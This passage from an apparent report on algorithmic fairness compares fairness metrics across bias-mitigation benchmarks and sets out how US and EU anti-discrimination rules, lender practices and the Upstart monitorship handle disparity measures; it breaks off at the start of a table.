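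Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, found something similar for images. They compared 13 alternatives to ordinary training on seven datasets, tuned every method separately, and averaged the results over five runs. They scored each model separately on demographic parity and equalised odds, with higher scores meaning smaller gaps.

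Six of the datasets have two classes, which gives 78 comparisons with ordinary training. The two scores moved in the same direction in 59 of them and in opposite directions in 17. In the other two, one score didn't change. Whenever both scores changed by at least a point, they moved in the same direction.

### Where the measures part

Two measures can improve together by very different amounts. Chen and colleagues used a rank correlation, which doesn't reveal this because it only compares the order of the changes. The next table shows the difference between the better-off group and the other one, calculated from Chen and colleagues' average rates over the 32 tasks. A negative number means the order of the groups has reversed.

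| Method | Selection rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Adversarial training | 0.108 | 0.005 | 0.099 |
| Post-processing for equalised odds | 0.073 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting | 0.061 | −0.015 | 0.024 |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the average difference in TPR but barely changed the average difference in FPR, and it left three quarters of the difference in selection rates. Measuring only equal opportunity would miss these remaining differences. Post-processing for equalised odds halved the difference in selection rates without targeting it, and reweighting overcorrected the difference in TPR but left a difference in selection rates. These are differences between averages over all the tasks, so the gaps in individual tasks may be larger.

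In Tan and colleagues' results, which method looks best can also depend on the measure chosen. In one of their datasets, CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph has wavy hair, and the groups are men and women. The methods GapReg and MCDP both add a penalty on group differences to the loss.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalised odds score | Demographic parity score |
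|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6% | 6.8 points | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| GapReg | 85.6% | 5.9 points | 93.9 | 75.9 |
| MCDP | 80.3% | 7.5 points | 89.6 | 93.1 |

GapReg is better on equalised odds, and MCDP is much better on demographic parity. MCDP also lowers accuracy by six points and widens the gap in accuracy between men and women. On HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions with younger and older patients as the groups, GapReg improved the two scores by more similar amounts, from 86.8 to 98.2 for equalised odds and from 81.5 to 96.7 for demographic parity.

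The accuracy gap is the measure that moves least reliably with the others. Over the same 78 comparisons, it improved or worsened together with the equalised odds score 42 times, and one improved while the other worsened 35 times, which is little better than chance. (For the two medical datasets, Tan and colleagues use the gap in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one.) In a task of detecting whether a person's face is visible, GapReg raised the equalised odds score from 96.5 to 98.9 but widened the accuracy gap from 4.3 to 6.3 points.

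The measures can also diverge when the model stays the same. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained one classifier on the biographies and calculated nine measures of gender bias on three versions of the test data. In the original version, over 90% of the nurses are women. They balanced the other two so that every occupation had equal numbers of men and women, repeating some biographies in one and removing some in the other.

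Balancing the data cut the measure of independence, which belongs to the same family as demographic parity, from 0.14 to 0.01, which makes sense because balancing removes differences in base rates. The sum of the TPR gaps over all occupations hardly moved, from 2.35 to 2.41 and 2.38 with the two ways of balancing. The measure of sufficiency, which is related to precision and calibration, fell from 1.94 to 0.74 when biographies were repeated and rose to 9.15 when some were removed. A developer who retrained a model and rebalanced the test data at the same time could therefore mistake the effect of the rebalancing for an improvement in the model.

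### Two constraints on the COMPAS data

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai applied demographic parity and equalised odds, one at a time, to models built from the COMPAS data. They checked the results against records of who was arrested again within two years. The positive label is "low risk", so the TPR is the share of people with no new arrest whom the model calls low risk, and the FPR is the same share among people with a new arrest. The table shows the gaps between 621 Black defendants and 623 others, calculated from the published counts. Each constraint has its own starting model.

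| Model | Called low risk | Selection gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before demographic parity | 76% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| After demographic parity | 98% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Before equalised odds | 65% | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| After equalised odds | 82% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The demographic parity constraint made the gaps small on all the measures, even though the base rates differ, by classifying nearly everyone as low risk. Only 23 of the 1,244 defendants were still classified as high risk, which left almost no room for a gap. Anyone who reads a report of several small gaps should check the selection rates as well as the differences between them.

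Cofone and Khern-am-nuai emphasise that the number of Black defendants wrongly called high risk fell from 63 to two, and the number of other defendants wrongly called high risk fell from 27 to one. They argue that the loss of measured accuracy doesn't really harm society because arrests are a biased record of crime. That is a serious objection to using rearrest as the true label. But the fall in these errors isn't evidence that the constrained model predicts better, since releasing everyone without using a model would have removed them all.

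The equalised odds constraint narrowed the TPR gap by more than two thirds but left most of the FPR gap, so the chosen model didn't satisfy equalised odds on these records. The selection gap shrank by more than the FPR gap did, although only the FPR gap was part of the target. One likely reason is that training and evaluation used different labels, since equal error rates against one label don't imply equal error rates against another. The original records don't say who reoffended, so the training probably used COMPAS's own risk categories as the truth, while the gaps in the table use new arrests.

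### Closing a gap by lowering the better-off group

A penalty on the difference between two groups falls just as much when the better-off group does worse as when the other group does better, so only the loss term penalises worse predictions.

Chen and colleagues found that the eight methods significantly lowered the better-off group's selection rate in 133 of 256 cases and raised it in 19. The methods significantly raised the other group's rate in 164 cases and lowered it in eight. TPRs followed the same pattern, falling for the better-off group in 130 cases and rising for the other group in 142. The more any of the three fairness measures improved, the more the better-off group's rates tended to fall.

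Some individual losses were large. In one task, a method that rebalances the training data cut the better-off group's TPR from 0.54 under the ordinary model to 0.18, so two thirds fewer qualified people in that group received the favourable decision.

Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum and distinguish it from levelling down, in which every group loses. They report that earlier studies of images and text had found levelling down, whereas in their own tabular tasks the worse-off group usually gained. But some of the gain comes from a higher FPR, meaning more unqualified people received the favourable decision. This benefits them, although it doesn't always benefit a borrower who then can't repay.

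Tan and colleagues' image results include a good deal of levelling down. In 39 of 90 combinations of method and dataset, the selected model was less accurate on the test data for both groups than a carefully tuned ordinary model. GapReg did well on equalised odds and demographic parity, but it was less accurate for both groups on five of the seven datasets and never more accurate for both. RandAugment, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, was more accurate for both groups on all seven, although its effects on those two measures were mostly small.

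Shen and colleagues use a penalty that, for each occupation, gives more weight to the group with the higher loss and less weight to the group with the lower loss. To measure the effect of each adjustment, they also trained separate models with only one of them. On the biographies, raising the weight of the worse-off group alone reduced the RMS gap from 0.167 to 0.090. Lowering the weight of the better-off group alone increased the gap to 0.192 and made the model much worse at recognising the less common occupations. On the tweets, the two adjustments worked about equally well on their own, and the full penalty worked better than either.

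Chen and colleagues tried to avoid taking anything from the better-off group by applying MirrorFair only to the worse-off group and keeping the ordinary model's decisions for everyone else. MirrorFair combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on altered data. Accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everybody, and the overall selection rate was only 0.01 higher on average.

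Lowering group B's threshold until the selection rates match, without changing group A's, works only if the number of favourable decisions can grow. For Model 1, it raises the number of applicants selected from 820 to 1,000, and 160 of the 180 additional people are unqualified. A lender could decide to accept that, but an employer with 820 jobs would have to turn away someone from group A for every extra person it hired from group B.

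## What anti-discrimination rules specify and what they leave open

The law occasionally determines which gap a developer should reduce. More often, a rule names a measure without specifying how large a gap is acceptable, or prohibits discrimination without naming a measure. The table lists seven rules from most to least exact.

| Rule | What it compares between groups | Number to meet |
|---|---|---|
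| Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department (2022) | The people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who see it | A difference of at most 10%, for a stated share of advertisements |
| Four-fifths rule (US federal agencies, 1978) | Selection rates | A ratio of 0.8, as a rule of thumb |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) | Selection rates | None |
| Title VII (US employment law) | The effects of an employment practice | None |
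| Colorado's AI Act (2024, now repealed) | "Algorithmic discrimination" | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | "Possible biases" in data | None |
| Colorado's replacement law (2026) | No group comparison | None |

None of the seven requires equal TPRs or equal FPRs.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for example by refusing to hire women. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification.

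The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

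Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to include the doctrine. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises the rest of the government on law, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
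2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Title VII doesn't specify how large a disparity must be to count as adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies set out a four-fifths rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller disparity can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

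If an employer used Model 1 to hire, its impact ratio would be 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64, which fails the 0.8 threshold. To reach 0.8, the employer could select 400 people from group B instead of 320. It could also do so without helping anyone in group B, by selecting 400 people from group A instead of 500 (0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8).

The four-fifths rule is a tolerant version of demographic parity because it uses only selection rates. Model 1 has no gap in TPR or FPR, but this doesn't affect the result. The perfect predictor, which selects exactly the qualified people, has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40, even lower than Model 1's.

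The formula for selection rates shows when a model that satisfies equalised odds can pass. With a TPR of T and an FPR of F in both groups, and base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the condition is:

[F + 0.2 × (T − F)] / [F + 0.5 × (T − F)] ≥ 0.8

This simplifies to F ≥ T / 2. To keep Model 1's TPR of 0.8 and its equal error rates, an employer would have to select at least 40% of the unqualified applicants, twice as many as now.

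Because the rule uses a ratio, its strictness also depends on the share of applicants the employer selects. If a model selects 98% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio is 0.82 and the model passes, although it rejects members of B ten times as often. If it selects 1% of A and 0.7% of B, the ratio is 0.70 and it fails, although the rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

### The justification defence

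Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't make a model unlawful, because the rule applies only to the first of the three steps. At the second step, Model 1's owner could point out that in both groups the model is four times as likely to select a qualified applicant as an unqualified one. Of the 820 people it selects, 68% are qualified, compared with 35% of all applicants. These figures are decent evidence that the model helps the employer find people who can do the job.

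At the third step, someone challenging Model 1 could propose Model 2, which has an impact ratio of 1.00 and selects 530 qualified people out of 800, or 66%. Whether Model 2 is "equally effective" depends on how much weight a court gives to a difference of two percentage points and 30 qualified people, and the statute sets no margin. If the court thought the difference mattered, the employer could keep Model 1 and its unequal selection rates. Disparate impact law is therefore best described as demographic parity with a justification defence, and the strength of that defence determines how close the law comes to requiring parity.

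Model 2 also carries a legal risk, because applying different thresholds to the two groups could bring a claim of disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better than the others and it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim. A developer who sees a ratio of 0.64 therefore can't assume that every way of raising it is lawful.

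The first step also limits which statistics count. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at a salmon cannery compared the high share of nonwhite workers in cannery jobs with the low share in other jobs. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison and required them to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. Congress reversed another part of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement. The position-by-position audit that Bommasani and colleagues recommend for hiring algorithms fits this requirement better than a pooled figure, because it connects a disparity to the model that produced it.

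### Rules that name a measure

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the impact ratio, but neither the law nor its rules set a minimum such as 0.8. Employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before they use it, and must publish a summary of the results. The rules require impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An employer with Model 1 would have to publish its impact ratio of 0.64 but could go on using the model, though anyone considering a Title VII claim could also see that figure.

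Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the decision to the employer. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The median can be far from the employer's threshold. Model 1's threshold selects 820 of the 2,000 applicants, while 1,000 score above the median. If the score's ROC curve is straight between the two thresholds described earlier, about 582 people from group A and 418 from group B score above the median. The auditor would publish a ratio of 0.72, although the ratio for the employer's actual decisions is 0.64.

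The rules also let an auditor leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing some very noisy ratios but leaves the smallest groups without a figure. Because the audit uses only selection rates, the lazy selector would get a perfect ratio of 1.00.

Meta's settlement with the Justice Department was much more exact. The department had alleged that Meta's advertising system discriminated in deciding which users saw housing advertisements, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. In June 2022 Meta agreed to build a system that would reduce differences by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity between the eligible audience (the users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices) and the actual audience. They agreed on the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the difference by sex had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and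 the difference by estimated race or ethnicity had to be no more than 10% for 81.0% of them. An outside reviewer checked compliance, under court oversight due to last until June 2026.

The settlement fixed the comparison, the tolerance, the share of cases that had to fall within it and the deadline. Its measure is a form of demographic parity. Equalised odds could hardly have been used, because it requires true labels and nobody has one for who "should" see an advertisement.

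The 10% limit can be compared with the four-fifths rule by treating the 2,000 applicants as an eligible audience and the people a model selects as the actual one. Group B makes up 50% of the applicants and 39% of those Model 1 selects, a difference of 11 points, so Model 1 would narrowly exceed the limit. With two groups of equal size, a difference of exactly 10 points means that group B makes up 40% of those selected, an impact ratio of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Meta's limit for a single advertisement was therefore looser than the four-fifths rule, and up to 19% of advertisements could exceed it for race or ethnicity. However, Meta had no justification defence, so an advertisement over the limit counted against the target whatever the reason.

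### Rules that leave the measure open

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems that businesses used for important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, insurance and lending. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), these businesses would have had to run a risk management programme, carry out yearly impact assessments, inform consumers and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, two existing legal ideas, but did not choose a measure for either. Model 1's owner could have reported both the impact ratio of 0.64 and the equal error rates, with no way to determine from the definition which result mattered.

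The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the AI company xAI sued on 9 April to stop it. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

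The new law focuses on informing people and letting them contest decisions. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, when an automated tool makes an important decision that goes against someone, the business must give that person a plain-language description of the tool's role within 30 days. The person can ask for the personal data the tool used, have factual errors corrected and request a meaningful human review. By 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, the state's attorney general must issue rules clarifying the disclosures.

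These rights could widen the selection gap between groups even if they worked perfectly. Model 1 rejects 1,180 people, of whom 140 are qualified, 100 from group A and 40 from group B. Suppose all 140 ask for a review, the reviewers approve them all, and no other decision changes. The TPR is then 1 in both groups, and the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.36. The selection gap grows from 0.18 to 0.24, and the impact ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.60, so a business that also had to satisfy the four-fifths rule would be further from passing.

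Other laws still prohibit discrimination by automated tools after SB 26-189. According to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, the new law also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts. A vendor and its customer therefore each have a reason to know the model's gaps, though the law doesn't specify which ones to calculate.

The EU AI Act covers a similar list of high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. The Act allows them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, which removes one obstacle to measuring gaps.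 Neither the Act nor EU equality law specifies which gaps to measure. Under the EU rule on indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, a neutral practice must not put a group at a particular disadvantage unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

European standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards, including one on managing bias, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on uses such as hiring and credit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest, so that the standards could be ready first. Providers therefore need to check which date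 currently applies. A bias standard might name one measure, but it could just as easily list several and require providers to justify their choice.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has been withdrawing from disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give it low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel went further in its opinion on employment of 9 June 2026, concluding that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional.

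The opinion mainly argues that disparate-impact liability can push employers into disparate treatment. Nearly every hiring procedure has a disparate impact on some group, so nearly every employer could face a claim. If justifying a procedure is difficult and expensive, the safest course is to balance the numbers by race. In the office's view, the guidelines made justification difficult, because an employer who wanted to show that a test predicts job performance had to meet 34 documentation requirements that the guidelines class as essential. The opinion calls the result a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The three steps likewise imply that the weaker the defence available to employers, the closer the law comes to requiring equal selection rates, which is demographic parity.

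The Office of Legal Counsel would make the defence much stronger. In its reading, a practice only has to be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumptively job-related. The person complaining must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. Under this reading the employer could almost certainly defend Model 1, because Model 2 finds 30 fewer qualified people. The ratio of 0.64 would be little more than a reason to question the employer's intentions.

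That reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the employer lost although the courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious in that case. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. This history may explain why the Court was suspicious, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives.

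The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private lawsuits and state-law claims can continue, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer who stopped checking its selection rates because of the opinion could still lose a case brought by an applicant.

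The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, and it was under review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove the official text of the four-fifths rule. The three steps would remain because they are in the statute, but courts would have to judge the size of a disparity without the agencies' threshold. New York's auditors would still calculate impact ratios, because the city defines the ratio in its own rules.

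Changes in lending have gone further because the agency has already amended its regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in credit, and Regulation B implements it. For decades Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a practice with a discriminatory effect and no adequate justification could break the law whatever the lender intended. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a final rule issued on 22 April 2026. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation's official page, states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The same rule stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who can join special purpose credit programmes, which removes one direct way of narrowing a selection gap.

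The new version took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits challenge it. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, and two companies that help lenders test their models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May. They argue that the Act permits disparate-impact claims and that the CFPB has no power to remove them. They didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule stays in force while the parties file written arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of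 Fair Lending Protections*).

The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). But such claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep analysing disparate impact for that reason. One score can therefore be subject to different rules depending on the product. If a bank used Model 1 to approve both credit cards and mortgages, the CFPB would ignore the ratio of 0.64 for the cards, but a rejected mortgage applicant could still base a claim on it.

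### The "fairness trap"

*Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) argues that lawmakers who demand fairness without choosing a measure may be setting a trap for developers. Its example is a court system choosing a tool to assess whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. The first tool is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. The second has no such bias but makes slightly more errors for everyone. The third is as accurate as the first and as unbiased as the second but needs much more sensitive personal data. The court could not work out which tool to buy from any of the official frameworks on AI ethics.

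Bambauer and Zarsky argue that lawmakers make two mistakes that reinforce each other. They avoid setting priorities among accuracy, equality, privacy and transparency, because any explicit trade-off will anger somebody. They then criticise particular systems for falling short on one of these values, without asking whether improving it would worsen another. The EU AI Act, for example, requires accuracy, protection against bias and protection of privacy, but sets no minimum levels or order of priority.

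In the example of the 2,000 applicants, critics can fault Model 1 for its unequal selection rates and Model 2 for its unequal error rates. Because the groups' base rates differ, no useful model can avoid both criticisms.

One of Bambauer and Zarsky's cases is the first example of algorithmic discrimination in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. A lender's system charged applicants more to refinance a student loan if they had attended a historically Black university. The underlying study compared three invented applicants who differed only in whether they had attended Howard University, New Mexico State or New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the accusation of bias would stand if graduates of a mostly white university with similar admissions standards and career prospects to Howard's had been charged the same price as Howard's graduates.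 They also ask whether a price difference is enough to show bias, or whether Black borrowers must also default less often than white borrowers on the same terms. The first question points to conditional demographic parity and the second to calibration, but the Blueprint does not specify either measure.

They accept some criticisms of biased systems, including the Blueprint's complaint about a health algorithm that used past medical costs to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients had more often declined treatment, for financial and other reasons, so their costs understated their needs. Predicting a better target could reduce the bias without making the system less fair in any other way. The dilemma arises only once a developer has fixed such flaws and can improve one kind of fairness only by worsening another.

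They propose that where no statute, regulation or court decision settles a trade-off, almost any conscientious and well-considered choice should count as "fair enough", provided the system isn't needlessly bad in any respect. Otherwise, they warn, either firms will satisfy vague rules with paperwork that declares almost anything fair, or regulators will decide what the rules meant after the event, which gives firms no notice.

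The case for vague rules is that no single measure suits every use. Meta's targets worked as a precise rule because they covered one company and one kind of advertisement, with a known eligible audience. The same target would make little sense for bail, where the question is who is dangerous. Equalised odds would be awkward for advertisements because they have no true label. Even the four-fifths rule, which covers only employee selection, is lenient when an employer selects nearly everyone and harsh when it selects very few. A standard such as "reasonable care" lets regulators and courts adapt the requirement to each use, and developers can learn from their decisions.

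This defence depends on somebody making those decisions, and that currently looks like its weakest point. Colorado repealed its duty of reasonable care before any court could interpret it, US federal agencies are withdrawing from this area, and the EU's standards are late. The trap is probably less common than Bambauer and Zarsky imply, though. Chen and colleagues found that standard methods usually narrowed the selection gap, the TPR gap and the average odds difference together, so a developer with an unadjusted model can often reduce all three without knowing which one a regulator prefers. The conflict becomes serious for developers whose models already perform well and whose groups have very different base rates.

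The "fair enough" proposal also has a weakness, because it lets the firm that profits from the model choose the measure. Bambauer and Zarsky recommend that developers document and justify their decisions, but a firm can calculate every gap first and then write a justification for the measure on which its model does best. Model 1's owner would defend equalised odds, and Model 2's owner would defend demographic parity. A regulator could make this harder, without choosing a measure itself, by requiring firms to record their choice and reasons before they see the results.

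## What lenders and AI agents do when the target is vague

US federal law has prohibited discrimination in credit since the 1970s, but regulators never settled which gap between groups a lender should measure or how small it had to be. Developers who let AI agents build their models now face a similar problem, because an agent told only to make a model fair has to choose the measure and the limit itself or work without them.

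### How lenders measure disparities

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people involved in US fair lending, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated compliance team, and nearly all of them believed they had to test their models for discrimination. Many lenders first rank their models by risk, then test more thoroughly those that affect customers more directly, for example by approving or pricing loans.

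To avoid disparate treatment, staff check that no input is a protected attribute or an obvious stand-in for one. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of variables for this purpose. To look for disparate impact, they compare outcomes between groups. Participants named three measures:

- The adverse impact ratio is another name for the impact ratio.
- The marginal effect is the difference between two groups' approval rates, in percentage points.
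- The standardised mean difference is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. It suits interest rates and scores. If group B paid 1.5 points more interest than group A on average, and the standard deviation were 5 points, it would be 0.3.

If a lender used Model 1 to approve loans, the adverse impact ratio would be 0.64 and the marginal effect would be 18 percentage points. All three measures are related to demographic parity, so a lender can calculate them without true labels for the people it rejected.

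One lawyer's institution compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and rated the model as low risk if the predictions didn't widen the historical disparity. Suppose "qualified" means that an applicant would repay. Then 50% of group A and 80% of group B would default, a difference of 30 points. Model 1 rejects 50% of A and 68% of B, a difference of 18 points, so it would pass despite its approval-rate ratio of 0.64. This test takes past default rates at face value, although a group may have defaulted more often because it paid higher interest.

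Participants thought that lenders' tests varied partly because regulators had never chosen one. Practice converged where regulators did describe a method. Lenders usually don't know their customers' race, except in mortgage lending, and in 2014 the CFPB published a paper on estimating it from surnames and places of residence. Many participants described this method as the industry standard, although the paper only indicated that lenders could use it. One engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex, and showed little interest in other protected attributes, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

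### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

When a test reveals a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm. Most participants described drop-one analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model, checks its performance and disparity, and repeats with the next input. A model with 50 inputs yields only 50 alternatives, all similar to the original. Several participants considered the method outdated for complex models, which can often use the remaining inputs to recover most of what the removed one contributed.

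A few firms search much more widely. They train thousands of candidate models with different designs and pick the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1–2% of the original. This is far more likely to find a real improvement, but chance affects every measured disparity, and the smallest of several thousand is probably small partly by luck. The lender should therefore measure the chosen model's disparity again on fresh data.

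The result also depends heavily on the tolerance for lost performance. Replacing Model 1 with Model 2 raises the impact ratio from 0.64 to 1.00 but lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%. Leaving aside the legal risk of Model 2's separate thresholds, a lender would accept Model 2 if it tolerates a loss of two percentage points, but not if it tolerates only one.

A lender that counts profit might see a much larger drop. Suppose each good loan earns $100 and each bad one loses $100. Model 1 makes 560 good loans and 260 bad ones, for a profit of $30,000. Model 2 makes 530 good loans and 270 bad ones, for a profit of $26,000, or 13% less. Black and colleagues found that firms also differed in how they measured performance. Some used accuracy, and some forecast the money they would lose. Others used AUC or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest value of TPR − FPR at any threshold.

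Firms nearly always set the tolerance case by case, through negotiation between model-performance and fair-lending staff. One vendor called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". Some modellers wouldn't accept an alternative with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.49 if the original had 0.50. Two participants thought this was inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance slip by more than that before retraining it. Business executives make the final decision, and they can keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

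Many lenders make the search harder by keeping group data away from the people who build the models, because they fear that using it in development could count as disparate treatment. A separate team runs the tests. In some firms, that team can tell the modellers to change the model but can't show them the results, so they don't know what to change. One lender gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator that doesn't reveal anyone's race or ethnicity. The lender limits the number of runs, because a modeller who used the tool often enough could indirectly get at the group data.

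### Room to experiment and cover for doing little

Black and colleagues found that the lack of guidance had two opposite effects. At some firms, it gave staff room to experiment. One engineer's firm tried as many model designs as its budget allowed and used group data only to score the finished candidates, an arrangement its lawyers accepted. Another engineer found adversarial training far more effective than drop-one analysis. An official list of methods might have excluded both approaches.

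Other firms used the same uncertainty as an excuse for doing the minimum. One lawyer's firm often didn't test models that used ordinary credit data, partly because the legal expectations were unclear and partly because it wasn't sure what would change as a result. A former regulator knew of several companies that tolerated no loss of performance and defended this by pointing to their profits. Fair lending staff could then end up mostly writing justifications. A typical memo for the regulator lists the model's variables, its performance, the test results and the reasons for rejecting any alternatives.

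The interviews can't show which effect is more common, or whether the firms that searched hardest ended up with smaller disparities. The sample isn't representative, it leaves out small lenders and state regulators, and people may have described their employers' practices too favourably. Participants agreed more about motives, saying that regular regulatory examinations drove the work much more than the risk of lawsuits did. Since Black and colleagues collected their data, the CFPB has removed disparate impact from its lending regulation, so some of this testing may already have stopped.

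### The dispute over Upstart

Most of these negotiations are confidential, but one took place largely in public. Upstart is a US company whose machine-learning model helps banks and investors approve and price consumer loans. The model uses data on borrowers' education as well as more traditional information. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that the use of education data raised prices for people who had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed the finding, but that December it agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model, under an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation.

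The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), left the choice of tests to the monitor, Relman Colfax. The monitor also had to look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", which could mean no loss of accuracy or only a small one. The CFPB separately required Upstart to test for adverse impact and to research alternatives that met "legitimate business needs", a phrase that is no more precise.

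Choosing a measure caused little trouble in Upstart's case. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) uses the adverse impact ratio for approvals and the standardised mean difference for interest rates. A statistically significant disparity triggers a search for alternatives if the ratio is below 0.90 or the standardised difference is above 0.30. Only the approval ratio for Black applicants crossed its threshold. Upstart adopted the 0.90 threshold, although it is stricter than the four-fifths rule.

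The disagreement was over how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Upstart measures its model's error on several subsets of its data, using a score that reflects the risks of default and early repayment. Relman Colfax found that the average over five subsets had a standard error of 10 points. It reasoned that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty when it deployed a model, so an alternative should count as comparable if its average error was no more than 10 points higher. The table shows two of the alternatives it found.

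| | Milder alternative | Stronger alternative |
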